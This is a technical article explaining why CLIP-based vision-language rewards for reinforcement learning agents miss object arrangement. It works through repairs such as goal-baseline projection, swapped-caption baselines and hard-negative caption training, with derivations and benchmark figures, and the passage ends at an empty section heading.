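# Repairing contrastive vision-language rewards with baseline projection, hard negatives and task fine-tuning

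## How a contrastive reward works and what it misses

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. Such models are widely used to search and label pictures, but they also offer an easy way to tell a robot or a simulated character what to do. Someone writes the goal as a sentence, the model scores how well the current camera image matches it, and the score becomes the learner's reward. But these scores depend heavily on which things are in the picture and only weakly on their arrangement, so a learner can earn a high reward for the wrong arrangement.

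### From a caption to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, which is its only indication of what the task is. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

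Someone therefore has to supply a reward function, which is often the hard part. The pole's angle is enough for a pole-balancing task, but there is no obvious formula for kneeling, and learning one from human judgements takes a great many of them. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) proposed using CLIP to compute the reward, with the task described in a single sentence.

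In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts that they collected from the internet. The training did not involve agents. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns each text into a vector of the same length. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how well they match. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

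Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N cosines between its images and its texts. The step then changes both encoders a little, to raise the N cosines of the true pairs and lower the N² − N others. If s(i, j) is the cosine between image i and text j, and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns, the loss is

loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,i)/τ) ) ]

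The first logarithm is large and negative when another text in the batch matches image i better than its own text does. The second is likewise large and negative when another image matches text i better than image i does. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per step.

An early version of CLIP was trained to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned too slowly. Matching whole texts to whole images was easier and much more efficient. Later work found that a model can mostly solve this matching problem without knowing which object in an image is on top of which.

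To turn CLIP into a reward, one encodes the goal sentence once, giving a vector g. Whenever the agent reaches a state s, the simulator renders it as an image, and the image encoder gives a vector x. The cosine reward is

R(s) = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

Rocamonde and colleagues stored images as the agent acted, sent them through the encoder in batches, and ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the resulting rewards. Their encoders were frozen, meaning that the pretrained weights never changed. They trained a simulated humanoid to kneel this way, which shows that the method can work.

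Suppose a robot arm has a red block and a blue block on a table, and the goal is "a red block on a blue block". The arm can build the right stack or the upside-down one, with blue on red. Images of the two stacks contain the same blocks, colours and table, and the sentences that describe them contain the same words, so only the arrangement differs. A score that depends on what is present but not on how it is arranged gives both stacks the same reward.

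### Captions as bags of words

A bag of words is a representation of a text that records which words occur but not their order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how far CLIP and similar models fit that description. Their benchmark, ARO (for attribution, relation and order), has more than 50,000 cases, whereas earlier tests relied on a few hundred handmade examples.

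Most of the benchmark comes from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects, their properties and their relations. The relation test uses pairs of objects that each take up at least a quarter of the image's width and height. Each photograph is cropped to the two objects and given two captions from the same template, one correct and one with the nouns swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The test excludes symmetric relations such as "next to", because swapping the nouns doesn't change the meaning. This leaves 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. Another 28,748 cases swap adjectives instead. A model passes a case if the correct caption has the higher cosine similarity with the image, so random guessing scores 50%.

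CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes. It did worse on the relations that matter for stacking blocks, with 52% on "on" (1,684 cases) and 43% on "on top of" (201 cases). It scored 49% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of". Relations such as "looking at" (84%) raise the average, but for these one can often guess from the nouns alone which of the two is likely to be looking.

The third part of ARO tests whether a model can pick out a caption from among four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on captions from COCO and 59% on captions from Flickr30k, two standard photograph collections. Calling CLIP a "bag of words" model is therefore a slight exaggeration. Its embeddings carry some information about word order, but little when two sensible sentences differ only in who does what to whom.

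This problem had drawn little attention because models can do fairly well without word order on the usual test, retrieval, in which they have to find the right caption for an image among thousands. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the test with the words of every caption shuffled. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of the COCO images when the captions were intact and for 34% when they were shuffled. The paper describes losses of this kind as marginal, which understates CLIP's 16-point drop, but a model that finds the right caption a third of the time from shuffled words is clearly getting most of its information from the words themselves rather than their order.

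The same reasoning applies to training. A random batch of web captions almost never contains both "a red block on a blue block" and "a blue block on a red block". If only one caption in the batch mentions blocks, detecting blocks is enough to match it to its image, and the loss does almost nothing to make the encoders capture finer detail. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a remedy, adding such reordered captions to the batch.

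The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the main limitation of contrastive models, and cite an earlier finding that CLIP matched a picture of an eggplant and a lemon to "a purple lemon". They accept the explanation based on training and add one based on architecture. Each encoder ends by pooling its output into a single vector, and they argue that this mixes the adjectives and nouns of different objects, so the vector no longer shows which adjective belongs to which noun.

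### Two tests that can disagree

Compositional sensitivity here means how reliably a score separates the right arrangement of objects, attributes and relations from a wrong arrangement of the same parts. Caption tests measure it by checking whether the right caption scores above a wrong one for the same image, while image tests check whether the right image scores above a wrong one for the same caption. ARO contains only caption tests.

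A reward depends on the image test because the goal sentence stays the same throughout training while the agent changes the state, and therefore the image. The reward is calculated without checking whether "blue on red" would have scored higher or lower for the same image.

One might expect a model that passes one test to pass the other, but it need not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four scores for the two stacks are these:

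| | Image: red on blue | Image: blue on red |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence: "a red block on a blue block" | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Sentence: "a blue block on a red block" | 0.29 | 0.32 |

In each column, the model gives the right caption the higher score. But the agent only sees the top row, where the wrong stack gets the higher reward. The second image scores higher with every caption, perhaps because it is better lit, and that small advantage outweighs the effect of the arrangement.

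*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured both directions some months before ARO appeared. Experts assembled 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. For each example, a model passes the caption test if it chooses the correct caption for each image, and passes the image test if it chooses the correct image for each caption. Guessing gives 25% on either test, and people scored about 89% on both. CLIP scored 30.75% on the caption test and 10.5% on the image test. Every other model in the study also scored lower on the image test, and the paper leaves the cause open.

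The score of 10.5% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because of the pattern in the invented table. If the two captions have nearly identical embeddings, the image that scores higher for one caption will also score higher for the other. The model then fails the example every time, while random guessing would sometimes match both captions correctly.

Some Winoground examples depend on small or blurred objects or on odd uses of language, and a later analysis found that only 171 of the 400 really test composition. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, reran the test on those 171 with CLIP and with SigLIP 2-Giant, a much newer and larger model with the same two-encoder design. They also made their own test from computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, in which the wrong image swaps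 the objects' colours. These scenes look much more like a robot simulator than photographs do.

| Test set | Model | Caption test (%) | Image test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 25 | 25 |
| Winoground, all 400 (Thrush and colleagues) | CLIP | 30.75 | 10.5 |
| Winoground, 171 (Miranda and colleagues) | CLIP | 32.2 | 11.7 |
| Winoground, 171 (Miranda and colleagues) | SigLIP 2-Giant | 42.7 | 19.3 |
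| Rendered scenes, colours exchanged (Miranda and colleagues) | CLIP | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| Rendered scenes, colours exchanged (Miranda and colleagues) | SigLIP 2-Giant | 20.8 | 12.0 |

Removing the doubtful examples hardly changes CLIP's scores. The newer model scores higher throughout but is still below chance on every image test. On the rendered scenes, even the caption scores fall below chance, presumably because the two images, like the two captions, are nearly identical.

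Miranda and colleagues also found that the encoders capture more information than the single cosine shows. They cut each image into 270 overlapping crops and each caption into phrases, matched every phrase to its best crop, and averaged the cosines. On exchanged colours, this raised SigLIP 2-Giant's image-test score from 12.0% to 96.4% without any training. The result is consistent with the view of Pham and colleagues that pooling into one vector causes much of the problem. The method would help little with the two blocks, though, because both stacks contain a crop that matches "red block" and a crop that matches "blue block", and the relation between them would still be scored as before. It also gave no improvement on Winoground captions such as "a snake eats a bird", which do not break into parts.

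### Why a small error is enough

In image search, a user can glance past a wrong picture that ranks slightly too high. The same error is more serious for an agent, because training pushes it towards whatever states score highest. In the invented table, the wrong stack scores highest by 0.01. The agent collects that extra 0.01 at every step it spends there, so a good learning algorithm will find the difference and settle on the wrong stack. Sensible rewards in thousands of other states don't help if the agent has no reason to stay in them.

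The agent may favor the wrong stack even if it earns no more reward than the right one. If both earn the same reward and the upside-down stack is quicker to build, perhaps because the red block is already in a convenient place, the agent starts collecting reward sooner by building the upside-down stack.

A false-positive reward is one given in a state that does not meet the goal. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examines such rewards in agents that learn to follow instructions from cosine scores, and argues that they are more common than missing rewards for real success and potentially more harmful to learning. The second claim makes sense because an agent that misses a reward can keep exploring, while one that has found a false reward has a reason to stop.

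Generative vision-language models, which answer questions in words, can also produce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) used one to judge whether a robot had succeeded and found its yes-or-no answers too optimistic. On a hand-labelled sample of 40 attempts, counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives. Such a threshold can remove doubtful successes, but it cannot correct the order of two stacks when the wrong one has the higher score.

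Rocamonde and colleagues left the robustness of their rewards under this kind of optimisation to future work. They measured the success of the trained agents and the EPIC distance, which is how far apart two reward functions are, ignoring differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as a change of scale or a constant offset. For a goal that a state either meets or fails, EPIC distance equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the score and a yes-or-no label over a chosen set of states. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement.

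Computing this distance doesn't require training an agent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced the measure, also proved that it bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But *STARC* (2023) later proved that no measure of this type is sound, so a small distance can go with a large loss. A simpler problem here is that a correlation is an average over whichever states someone chose to label. If the labelled images include no upside-down stacks, or only one in a thousand, the distance can be very small even though the reward still scores the wrong stack higher.

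### Five repairs

Goal-baseline projection keeps the encoders frozen and moves the image embedding towards the line through the embeddings of the goal prompt and a neutral baseline prompt, such as "two blocks on a table", before scoring it. Rewording and averaging prompts also keeps the encoders frozen, but changes the text that the image is compared with. Training on hard negatives continues CLIP's training with captions that a small change has made wrong, such as swapping two nouns. Fine-tuning on task data adapts the model to images from the setting where the agent will work. The last repair splits the goal into yes-or-no conditions called predicates, such as "the red block is on the blue block", and checks each one with object detectors.

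## What the algebra of baseline projection allows and rules out

In the invented scores for the two stacks of blocks, the upside-down stack ranks higher because its image matches every sentence about blocks slightly better than the other image does. We can measure that general advantage with a sentence that leaves out the arrangement, such as "two blocks on a table", and discount it, which is roughly what goal-baseline projection does. Because the projection is a short formula applied to frozen embeddings, we can use algebra to learn much about its limits before training an agent.

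### The definition

Rocamonde and colleagues call the method goal-baseline regularization. It starts with a goal prompt, which describes the finished task, and a baseline prompt, which describes the setting in its default state regardless of the goal. For their simulated humanoid, the goal prompt was "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline was "a humanoid robot". For a cart balancing a pole, the two were "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and "pole and cart". The baselines name the things in the picture but leave out what the agent should do with them.

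Let s be the embedding of the current image, g that of the goal prompt and b that of the baseline prompt, each scaled to length 1. The cosine reward is then just the dot product s·g. Let L be the line that passes through g and b, and let proj s be the point on L closest to s. The new reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj s + (1 − α) s − g ‖²

The projection strength α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the image embedding stays in place, at 1 it moves all the way to the line, and in between it moves part of the way. The reward increases as the moved point gets closer to g.

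The direction from b to g is meant to represent the change from the default state to the finished task, so the rest of the image embedding is probably irrelevant. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that this direction may not capture everything relevant, so they tune α rather than fixing it at 1.

Their paper gives the definition, the two extreme cases and this intuition. The derivations that follow are reasoning from the definition, not published results.

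### Splitting the distance to the goal

The vector s − g leads from the goal to the image. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from b towards g. Then s − g splits into a part along the line and a remainder at right angles to it:

s − g = d₁u + d₂, where d₁ = (s − g)·u

The point on the line closest to s is g + d₁u. Putting this into the definition gives

α(g + d₁u) + (1 − α)(g + d₁u + d₂) − g = d₁u + (1 − α)d₂

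The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add:

R(s) = 1 − ½ [ d₁² + (1 − α)² ‖d₂‖² ]

Projection therefore leaves the distance along the line alone and shrinks the distance away from it.

At α = 0 the bracket is the whole squared distance ‖s − g‖², which equals 2 − 2 s·g for unit vectors, so the reward is s·g, the plain cosine reward.

At α = 1 only d₁ is left. Let m = s·g − s·b, the margin by which the image matches the goal prompt better than the baseline prompt, and let k = 1 − g·b, which is larger the more the two prompts differ. Since ‖g − b‖² = 2k, d₁ equals (m − k)/√(2k), and the reward becomes

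R(s) = 1 − (m − k)² / (4k)

As long as m stays below k, the reward rises with m, so full projection ranks states by s·g − s·b. When m equals k, the projected image lies exactly on g, and beyond that the reward falls because the projected image has overshot the goal. With g·b = 0.9, overshooting takes a margin above 0.1, which is large when s·g and s·b are around 0.3. Overshooting becomes a real possibility if the two prompts are nearly identical.

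For values of α in between, substituting ‖d₂‖² = 2(1 − s·g) − d₁² gives a simple result. If R₀ is the plain reward and R₁ is the reward under full projection, then

R(s) = (1 − α)² R₀(s) + [1 − (1 − α)²] R₁(s)

The partially projected reward is a weighted average of the rewards with no projection (α = 0) and full projection (α = 1). Full projection already has 75% of the weight at α = 0.5, and 96% at α = 0.8. This may partly explain why Rocamonde and colleagues found the method fairly insensitive to α, with most intermediate values better than 0 or 1. If both extremes rank one state above another, every α between them does too, and if they disagree, the order changes exactly once as α rises.

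### When projection changes the order

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot", and g·b = 0.9. An image of the robot kneeling scores 0.26 with the goal and 0.23 with the baseline. An image of it standing scores 0.27 and 0.26.

The plain reward is 0.01 higher for the standing image than for the kneeling one. But the standing image matches the baseline almost as well as it matches the goal, so its high score comes mostly from being a clear picture of a humanoid. Its margin is 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the kneeling image. With α = 1 and k = 0.1, the formula gives 0.98775 for kneeling and 0.97975 for standing, so kneeling scores 0.008 higher.

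Kneeling wins overall once its lead under full projection, suitably weighted, outweighs its deficit under the plain reward:

0.008 [1 − (1 − α)²] > 0.010 (1 − α)²

This simplifies to (1 − α)² < 4/9, or α > 1/3.

| Projection strength α | Reward for kneeling | Reward for standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.270 |
| 1/3 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| 1/2 | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.980 |

Only comparisons within a row matter. The rewards increase down the table because the formula drops most of the distance between images and sentences, which is large for every image.

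Projection could also make the ranking worse. If the kneeling image, rather than the standing one, had matched "a humanoid robot" unusually well, projection would have lowered its score relative to the standing image's. Even a better ranking need not produce a better agent. The humanoid poses that Rocamonde and colleagues failed to train without projection also failed with it.

### What a neutral baseline leaves unchanged

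Standing and kneeling are different enough that "a humanoid robot" can fit one better than the other. The two stacks of blocks are a harder case. Let g₁ be the embedding of "a red block on a blue block", g₂ that of "a blue block on a red block", and b that of "two blocks on a table". For any single image, the difference between the two margins is

(s·g₁ − s·b) − (s·g₂ − s·b) = s·(g₁ − g₂)

The baseline has cancelled, so if the model's scores did not distinguish the true sentence from the false one for this image, subtracting a neutral sentence's score from both does not help. The cancellation is exact for the margins. The full formula also involves k, which can differ a little between the two goals, but k depends only on the sentences and contains no information about which block is on top in the image.

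This settles the caption test. In the image test, which is the one that matters for a reward, the baseline does not cancel, because two images can match it to different degrees. To see what it does, one can split each score into two parts:

s·g₁ = c(s) + a(s)

s·g₂ = c(s) − a(s)

Here c(s) = ½ s·(g₁ + g₂) is the common part, which an image earns for matching both sentences. It reflects the blocks, the colours, the table and accidents such as the lighting. The arrangement part, a(s) = ½ s·(g₁ − g₂), is all that the two scores contain about which stack is in the picture. Subtracting the neutral baseline from the first score gives

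s·g₁ − s·b = [c(s) − s·b] + a(s)

The baseline changes the bracket and leaves a(s) as it was.

Applied to the invented scores from the earlier table, the split looks like this:

| | Score with g₁ | Score with g₂ | Common part | Arrangement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: red on blue (right) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.295 | +0.005 |
| Image: blue on red (wrong) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.315 | −0.005 |

The wrong stack scores 0.02 higher on the common part and 0.01 lower on the arrangement part, so its total is 0.01 higher. A neutral baseline can reverse this order if "two blocks on a table" also fits the wrong image better, by more than 0.01. The baseline then removes over half of the irrelevant 0.02 advantage, so the arrangement part determines which stack scores higher.

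A neutral baseline can repair a failed image test only by removing nuisance variation that was hiding a correct arrangement signal. If both images had the same arrangement part, even a perfect neutral baseline would leave them tied. If the arrangement part gave the wrong stack a higher score, removing the nuisance variation would make the reward rank that stack higher more consistently.

### The swapped caption as a baseline

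The definition doesn't require a neutral baseline. If the baseline is g₂, the goal sentence with its nouns swapped, the margin is s·g₁ − s·g₂ = 2a(s). The common part cancels completely, and we don't need to find a neutral sentence that matches it.

In the example, the right image gets 0.30 − 0.29 = 0.01 and the wrong image gets 0.31 − 0.32 = −0.01. Ranking the images by this difference picks the right one, unlike ranking them by the plain reward.

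This holds in general. Let s₁ be an image of the right stack and s₂ an image of the wrong one, and suppose the model passes the caption test on both:

s₁·g₁ > s₁·g₂ and s₂·g₂ > s₂·g₁

Then s₁·(g₁ − g₂) is positive and s₂·(g₁ − g₂) is negative, so the correct image scores higher, however large the common part is. Unlike the plain cosine, this score also has a meaningful zero. A positive score means the image fits the goal better than it fits the swapped sentence.

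Passing both caption tests is more than the difference needs. It ranks the two images correctly exactly when

s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ > s₁·g₂ + s₂·g₁

that is, when the two correct pairings have a higher total than the two wrong ones. Adding the two caption-test inequalities gives this condition, and so does adding the two image-test inequalities. An example that passes either of Winoground's tests is therefore one that the difference gets right.

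Subtracting the g₂ score from the g₁ score can still do harm when only g₁ matters. Suppose the right image scores 0.30 with g₁ and 0.31 with g₂, while the wrong image scores 0.29 and 0.28. The right image has the higher plain reward for g₁, but after subtraction it falls behind the wrong one, −0.01 to 0.01.

The swapped caption also works in the original formula if α is large enough. In the block example, full projection scores the right stack 0.01 higher for any k, while the plain reward scores the wrong stack higher by the same amount. The right stack therefore scores higher when (1 − α)² is below ½, which means α above about 0.29.

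Full projection can overshoot. It ranks the image with the larger margin first only if the average of the two images' margins is below k. Two sentences made of the same words may have a cosine as high as 0.995, which makes k only 0.005, so full projection would rank images with margins of 0.02 and 0 in the wrong order. Using the margin itself as the reward avoids this.

### How often the swapped caption could help

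Published tests on image-caption pairs give some idea of how much there is to gain. *ComCLIP* (2022), a paper on matching images to text without further training, reports that plain CLIP scored 31.25% on Winoground's caption test and 11.25% on its image test. CLIP passed both tests on 9.00% of the examples, a figure Thrush and colleagues call the group score.

By subtraction, 22.25% of the examples pass the caption test but fail the image test. A swapped-caption baseline would rank the images correctly in all of these. Including the examples that pass the image test, it would succeed on at least 33.5% of the total. The true figure could be higher, because subtracting the swapped caption's score can also give the correct ranking when both tests fail.

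Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, measured how often the condition on the two totals holds, though their aim was to evaluate models rather than design rewards. They argued that the group score understates models' ability because it requires several separate comparisons to be correct, and they proposed choosing the complete matching of images to captions with the highest total. For two images and two captions, this method picks the correct matching exactly when the inequality above holds, so their success rates are also the rates at which a swapped-caption reward would rank the right image first.

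| Test set, with the model SigLIP-B16 | Passes all separate comparisons (%) | Correct matching has the higher total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 50 |
| Winoground | 10.25 | 67 |
| ColorSwap | 30.33 | 88 |

Part of the jump from 10.25% to 67% comes from the easier criterion, on which guessing scores 50%. On Winoground the model is 17 points above chance, and ranking by the difference would still get about a third of the image pairs wrong. The result is much better on ColorSwap, where the captions swap colours between objects. The embeddings there usually contain which colour belongs to which object, but the common part hides this from the plain score.

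The outlook is worse for stacking blocks, since CLIP was close to chance on ARO's captions with "on" and "on top of". Those scores give little reason to expect a strong arrangement signal, but they don't prove that the information is missing. A model that prefers one of the two sentences whatever the image shows would also get half the caption tests wrong, and that constant preference cancels when the difference is used to compare two images.

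Tests on pairs of images cannot reveal another problem. The proof covers images of the two stacks, but an agent can also leave the blocks lying apart, knock one off the table or cover them both with its gripper. Neither sentence is true of these states, so their arrangement part could take almost any value. If an image of the blocks lying apart scored 0.27 with g₁ and 0.25 with g₂, its difference would be 0.02, twice that of the correct stack. An agent trained on the difference alone would then have no reason to stack the blocks.

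The common part is useful here, because the correct stack scores 0.30 with the goal, well above the scattered blocks' 0.27. Partial projection keeps some of that common part. If the two captions have a cosine of 0.98, the correct stack gets a higher reward than the wrong one when α is above 0.29, and a higher reward than the scattered blocks when α is below 0.8. At α = 0.5 the rewards are 0.824 for the correct stack, 0.819 for the wrong stack and 0.818 for the scattered blocks. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a swapped baseline might work best at an intermediate strength, because the plain reward can discourage states that match neither caption while the difference between the captions separates the two stacks.

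### Close relatives

No published agent seems to have trained with the swapped version of its goal sentence as the baseline. Several rewards are similar to this, and some predate goal-baseline projection.

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, proposed a framework called ZeST that takes differences on both sides. The user describes or shows a starting state as well as a goal. If s₀ is the embedding of the first image in the episode and g₀ that of the described starting state, the score with cosine similarity is

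R(s) = cos(s − s₀, g − g₀)

The cosine compares the change in the scene with the change the user asked for. Because it does not depend on length, a slight change in exactly the right direction can score higher than a large change in roughly the right direction.

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used a version with a dot product in their system, LAMP:

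R(s) = (s − s₀)·(g − g₀)

Multiplying this out gives s·(g − g₀) − s₀·(g − g₀). The second term is constant within an episode, so subtracting the first image does not change how states in that episode rank. The ranking depends only on the margin between the two sentences, s·(g − g₀). Full projection with g₀ as the baseline gives the same ranking, as long as no state overshoots.

LAMP is also the nearest precedent for an opposite caption. It took g₀ from a prompt for the inverse action, so "close microwave" was the baseline for "open microwave". Adeniji and colleagues report that this reward, computed with CLIP, "can also perform reasonably well", though another model gave more consistent results. The experiment provides little evidence about arrangements. The agent used the language reward only in a preliminary phase, alongside an exploration bonus that usually had nine times the weight. It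 then used a hand-written reward to learn the actual task, picking up a cup. An open microwave also looks quite different from a closed one, whereas the two stacks contain the same visible parts.

Cui and colleagues tested ranking more directly. They gave ZeST images recorded as a simulated robot worked in a kitchen, and checked how many of the 25 highest-scoring images showed the finished task. Over six tasks, CLIP averaged 90.8% when the user specified the goal with images from the same kitchen, 60.7% with photographs from the internet, and 9.8% with sentences. The result with sentences was slightly below the 11.4% expected from choosing at random, and most of the successes with sentences came from one task, opening one of the doors.

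Taking differences was evidently not enough to make sentences work as goals. The gap between 90.8% and 9.8% suggests that the weak spot is the link between text and images, since the image embeddings could separate finished from unfinished tasks when the goal was also an image. Cui and colleagues also say their method suits tasks in which success changes an object's appearance rather than its position, which excludes the blocks.

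Another relative comes from simulated driving. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, pair a positive goal with a negative one and call the pair a contrasting language goal. With weights p and q that sum to 1, the reward is

R(s) = p (s·g₊) − q (s·g₋)

They set both weights to 0.5, which makes the reward half the margin between the two sentences. If the two sentences were the block captions, the general formula would be

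R(s) = (p − q) c(s) + a(s)

The common part cancels completely only when the weights are equal. With the invented scores, the right stack ranks first as long as p is below 0.75, so the negative sentence needs only slightly more than a quarter of the total weight to correct the order.

Huang and colleagues give as examples the sentences "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". These differ in what is on the road, which is the kind of difference CLIP handles best. The paper includes a theorem that maximising the reward leads the agent towards the positive goal and away from the negative one, but the theorem assumes that the embeddings accurately capture the content of images and sentences, which is doubtful for swapped captions.

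Their system also clips the reward to between −0.03 and 0 before rescaling it, so every image that matches the positive sentence better than the negative one gets the same maximum reward. With the block captions, this clipping would give the maximum reward to every state with a positive difference, including the scattered blocks in the example above.

Huang and colleagues contrast their reward with an earlier one, LORD, which uses only the negative goal and defines the reward as 1 − s·g₋. With the block scores, the right stack gets 0.71 and the wrong one 0.68, but only because the wrong image matches both sentences better, and a closer match to the negative one lowers the reward. An image with no blocks would probably score even higher.

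The most recent relative replaces the direction between sentences with one between images. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, break a robot task into stages and take the direction d from an image of the start of each stage to an image of its end. They apply the same kind of projection as Rocamonde and colleagues, so the moved image embedding is

s′ = s₀ + td + (1 − α)e

where t measures how far the image has moved along d, and e is whatever lies at right angles to it. The reward is the cosine between s′ and the embedding of the stage's instruction, which they project separately, using "robot arm" as a neutral baseline. Their proof that e shrinks by a factor of 1 − α matches what happens to d₂ above, and they express it as a signal-to-noise ratio that grows by 1/(1 − α)².

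That ratio counts everything along d as signal. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that t rises with task progress on average. If the start image shows two separate blocks and the end image shows the red block on the blue one, much of d may represent the blocks coming together. Stacking blue on red would produce just as much of that change. Using an image of the blue-on-red stack as the start image would give a direction that depends mainly on which block is on top, provided that the image encoder gives the two stacks different embeddings.

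## How training on hard-negative captions works and what it gains

Training on hard-negative captions, such as "a blue block on a red block" for a picture of a red block on a blue one, changes the encoders. Projection leaves them frozen, so it can only use differences they already represent.

### Why ordinary training puts little pressure on word order

The image-to-text half of CLIP's loss is the one in which captions compete for an image. For a single image, it comes to

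loss = log( 1 + Σⱼ exp((sⱼ − s₀)/τ) )

Here s₀ is the image's cosine similarity with its own caption, sⱼ is its cosine similarity with wrong caption j, and τ is the temperature, a scaling factor from CLIP's original loss. Each wrong caption adds a term that shrinks quickly as its score falls further below the correct caption's.

Suppose τ is 0.01, the true caption scores 0.30, and 32,767 unrelated captions score 0.15 each. Each unrelated caption adds e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.0000003. Together they add 0.01, so the loss is about 0.01 and the model has almost nothing left to learn from this image. Now suppose the only wrong caption is a swapped one that scores 0.29. It adds e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the loss is about 0.31. One swapped caption therefore produces about thirty times the loss of a whole batch of unrelated ones. To reduce the loss to 0.01, training has to widen the gap between the two captions'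 scores from 0.01 to about 0.046. Since both captions contain the same words, training can do this only by making the embeddings depend on word order.

### Making the wrong captions

The first method, NegCLIP, came from the same paper as the ARO benchmark. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a grammar-tagging program to swap two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or longer noun phrases in a caption. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". They made up to five such wrong versions of each caption and picked one at random for each pass through the training data.

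Blind swapping also produces nonsense, such as "a person riding on four slope", an example from *TripletCLIP* by Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024). They had a language model rewrite the captions instead. They prompted it for a description of the same length that could not fit the same image. The model wrote 13 million wrong captions in three days on eight GPUs.

Fluent rewrites also have a drawback for the two blocks, because they mostly replace a word, as when "a brown horse" becomes "a blue horse". An encoder that ignores word order can still reject the new caption because the replacement word doesn't fit the picture. Only a swap keeps all the words, so the encoder has to use their order to tell the two captions apart.

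A caption rewritten to be wrong can also be true by accident. If a program changes "a happy dog" to "a playful dog" without checking the picture, training may penalize a correct description. To prevent this, *FineGen* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one model to propose each wrong caption, another to check it against the image, and a third to revise the captions that failed. This produced 147,000 wrong captions for ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuning on them raised accuracy on the hard cases of an attribute test by 14.4%.

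Wrong images are harder to make than wrong captions. Patel and colleagues gave each wrong caption to an image generator, but the resulting image may differ from the original in many other ways. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took its pairs from a dataset of about 4 million image edits, in which the images before and after an edit differ mainly in the edited detail.

### From the softmax to the encoders

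NegCLIP puts the swapped captions into the same softmax as the ordinary ones. As *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) writes it out, the image-to-text loss for a batch of N pairs is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s̃(i,j)/τ) ) ]

where s̃(i, j) is the cosine between image i and the swapped version of caption j. Each image now competes with 2N captions. The text-to-image half stays as it was, because a swapped caption has no matching image. The added terms therefore train the caption test, whereas a reward depends on the image test. NegCLIP partly compensates by adding to the batch, for each image, one of the three images most similar to it. These are close competitors, but they rarely show the same objects in a different arrangement.

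The text encoder has to separate the true caption from the swapped one before the image encoder can learn much from the difference between them. Let v be the image embedding, t and t̃ the embeddings of the true and swapped captions, and p the softmax probability of the swapped caption, about 0.27 in the example above. The swapped caption's contribution to the gradient step moves v in the direction t − t̃ with strength p/τ. It also moves t towards v and t̃ away from v. A swapped-caption baseline uses the same difference, t − t̃. When the text encoder gives the two captions nearly the same embedding, this difference is tiny, and the image encoder receives almost no signal from it.

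The text encoder can also lower the loss on its own by learning to give odd sentences a low score with every image. The gains reported below may or may not persist in tests that rule out this shortcut.

The example is simpler than a real batch. If ten other captions score 0.28, perhaps because they describe similar scenes, they add 1.35 to the sum, while the swapped caption adds only 0.37. Most of the gradient then goes into separating the image from those ten. *Concrete Jungle* (Im, Madhwal and Gupta, 2026) measured this during training and found that ordinary wrong captions took at least 72% of the gradient at a batch size of 1,024. Smaller batches gave the hard negatives a larger share, but cutting the size to 256 made the model worse at both composition and general tasks.

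One remedy is a separate loss that compares the true caption only with its hard negative. In the example with ten similar captions, this doubles the swapped caption's p from 0.135 to 0.27. Im and colleagues instead kept the shared softmax and added a margin to the hard negative's score after the score was divided by τ. A margin of 2 is equivalent to raising the swapped caption's cosine by 0.02, from 0.29 to 0.31, and it increases that caption's share of the total push from 21% to 67%.

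### What NegCLIP gained

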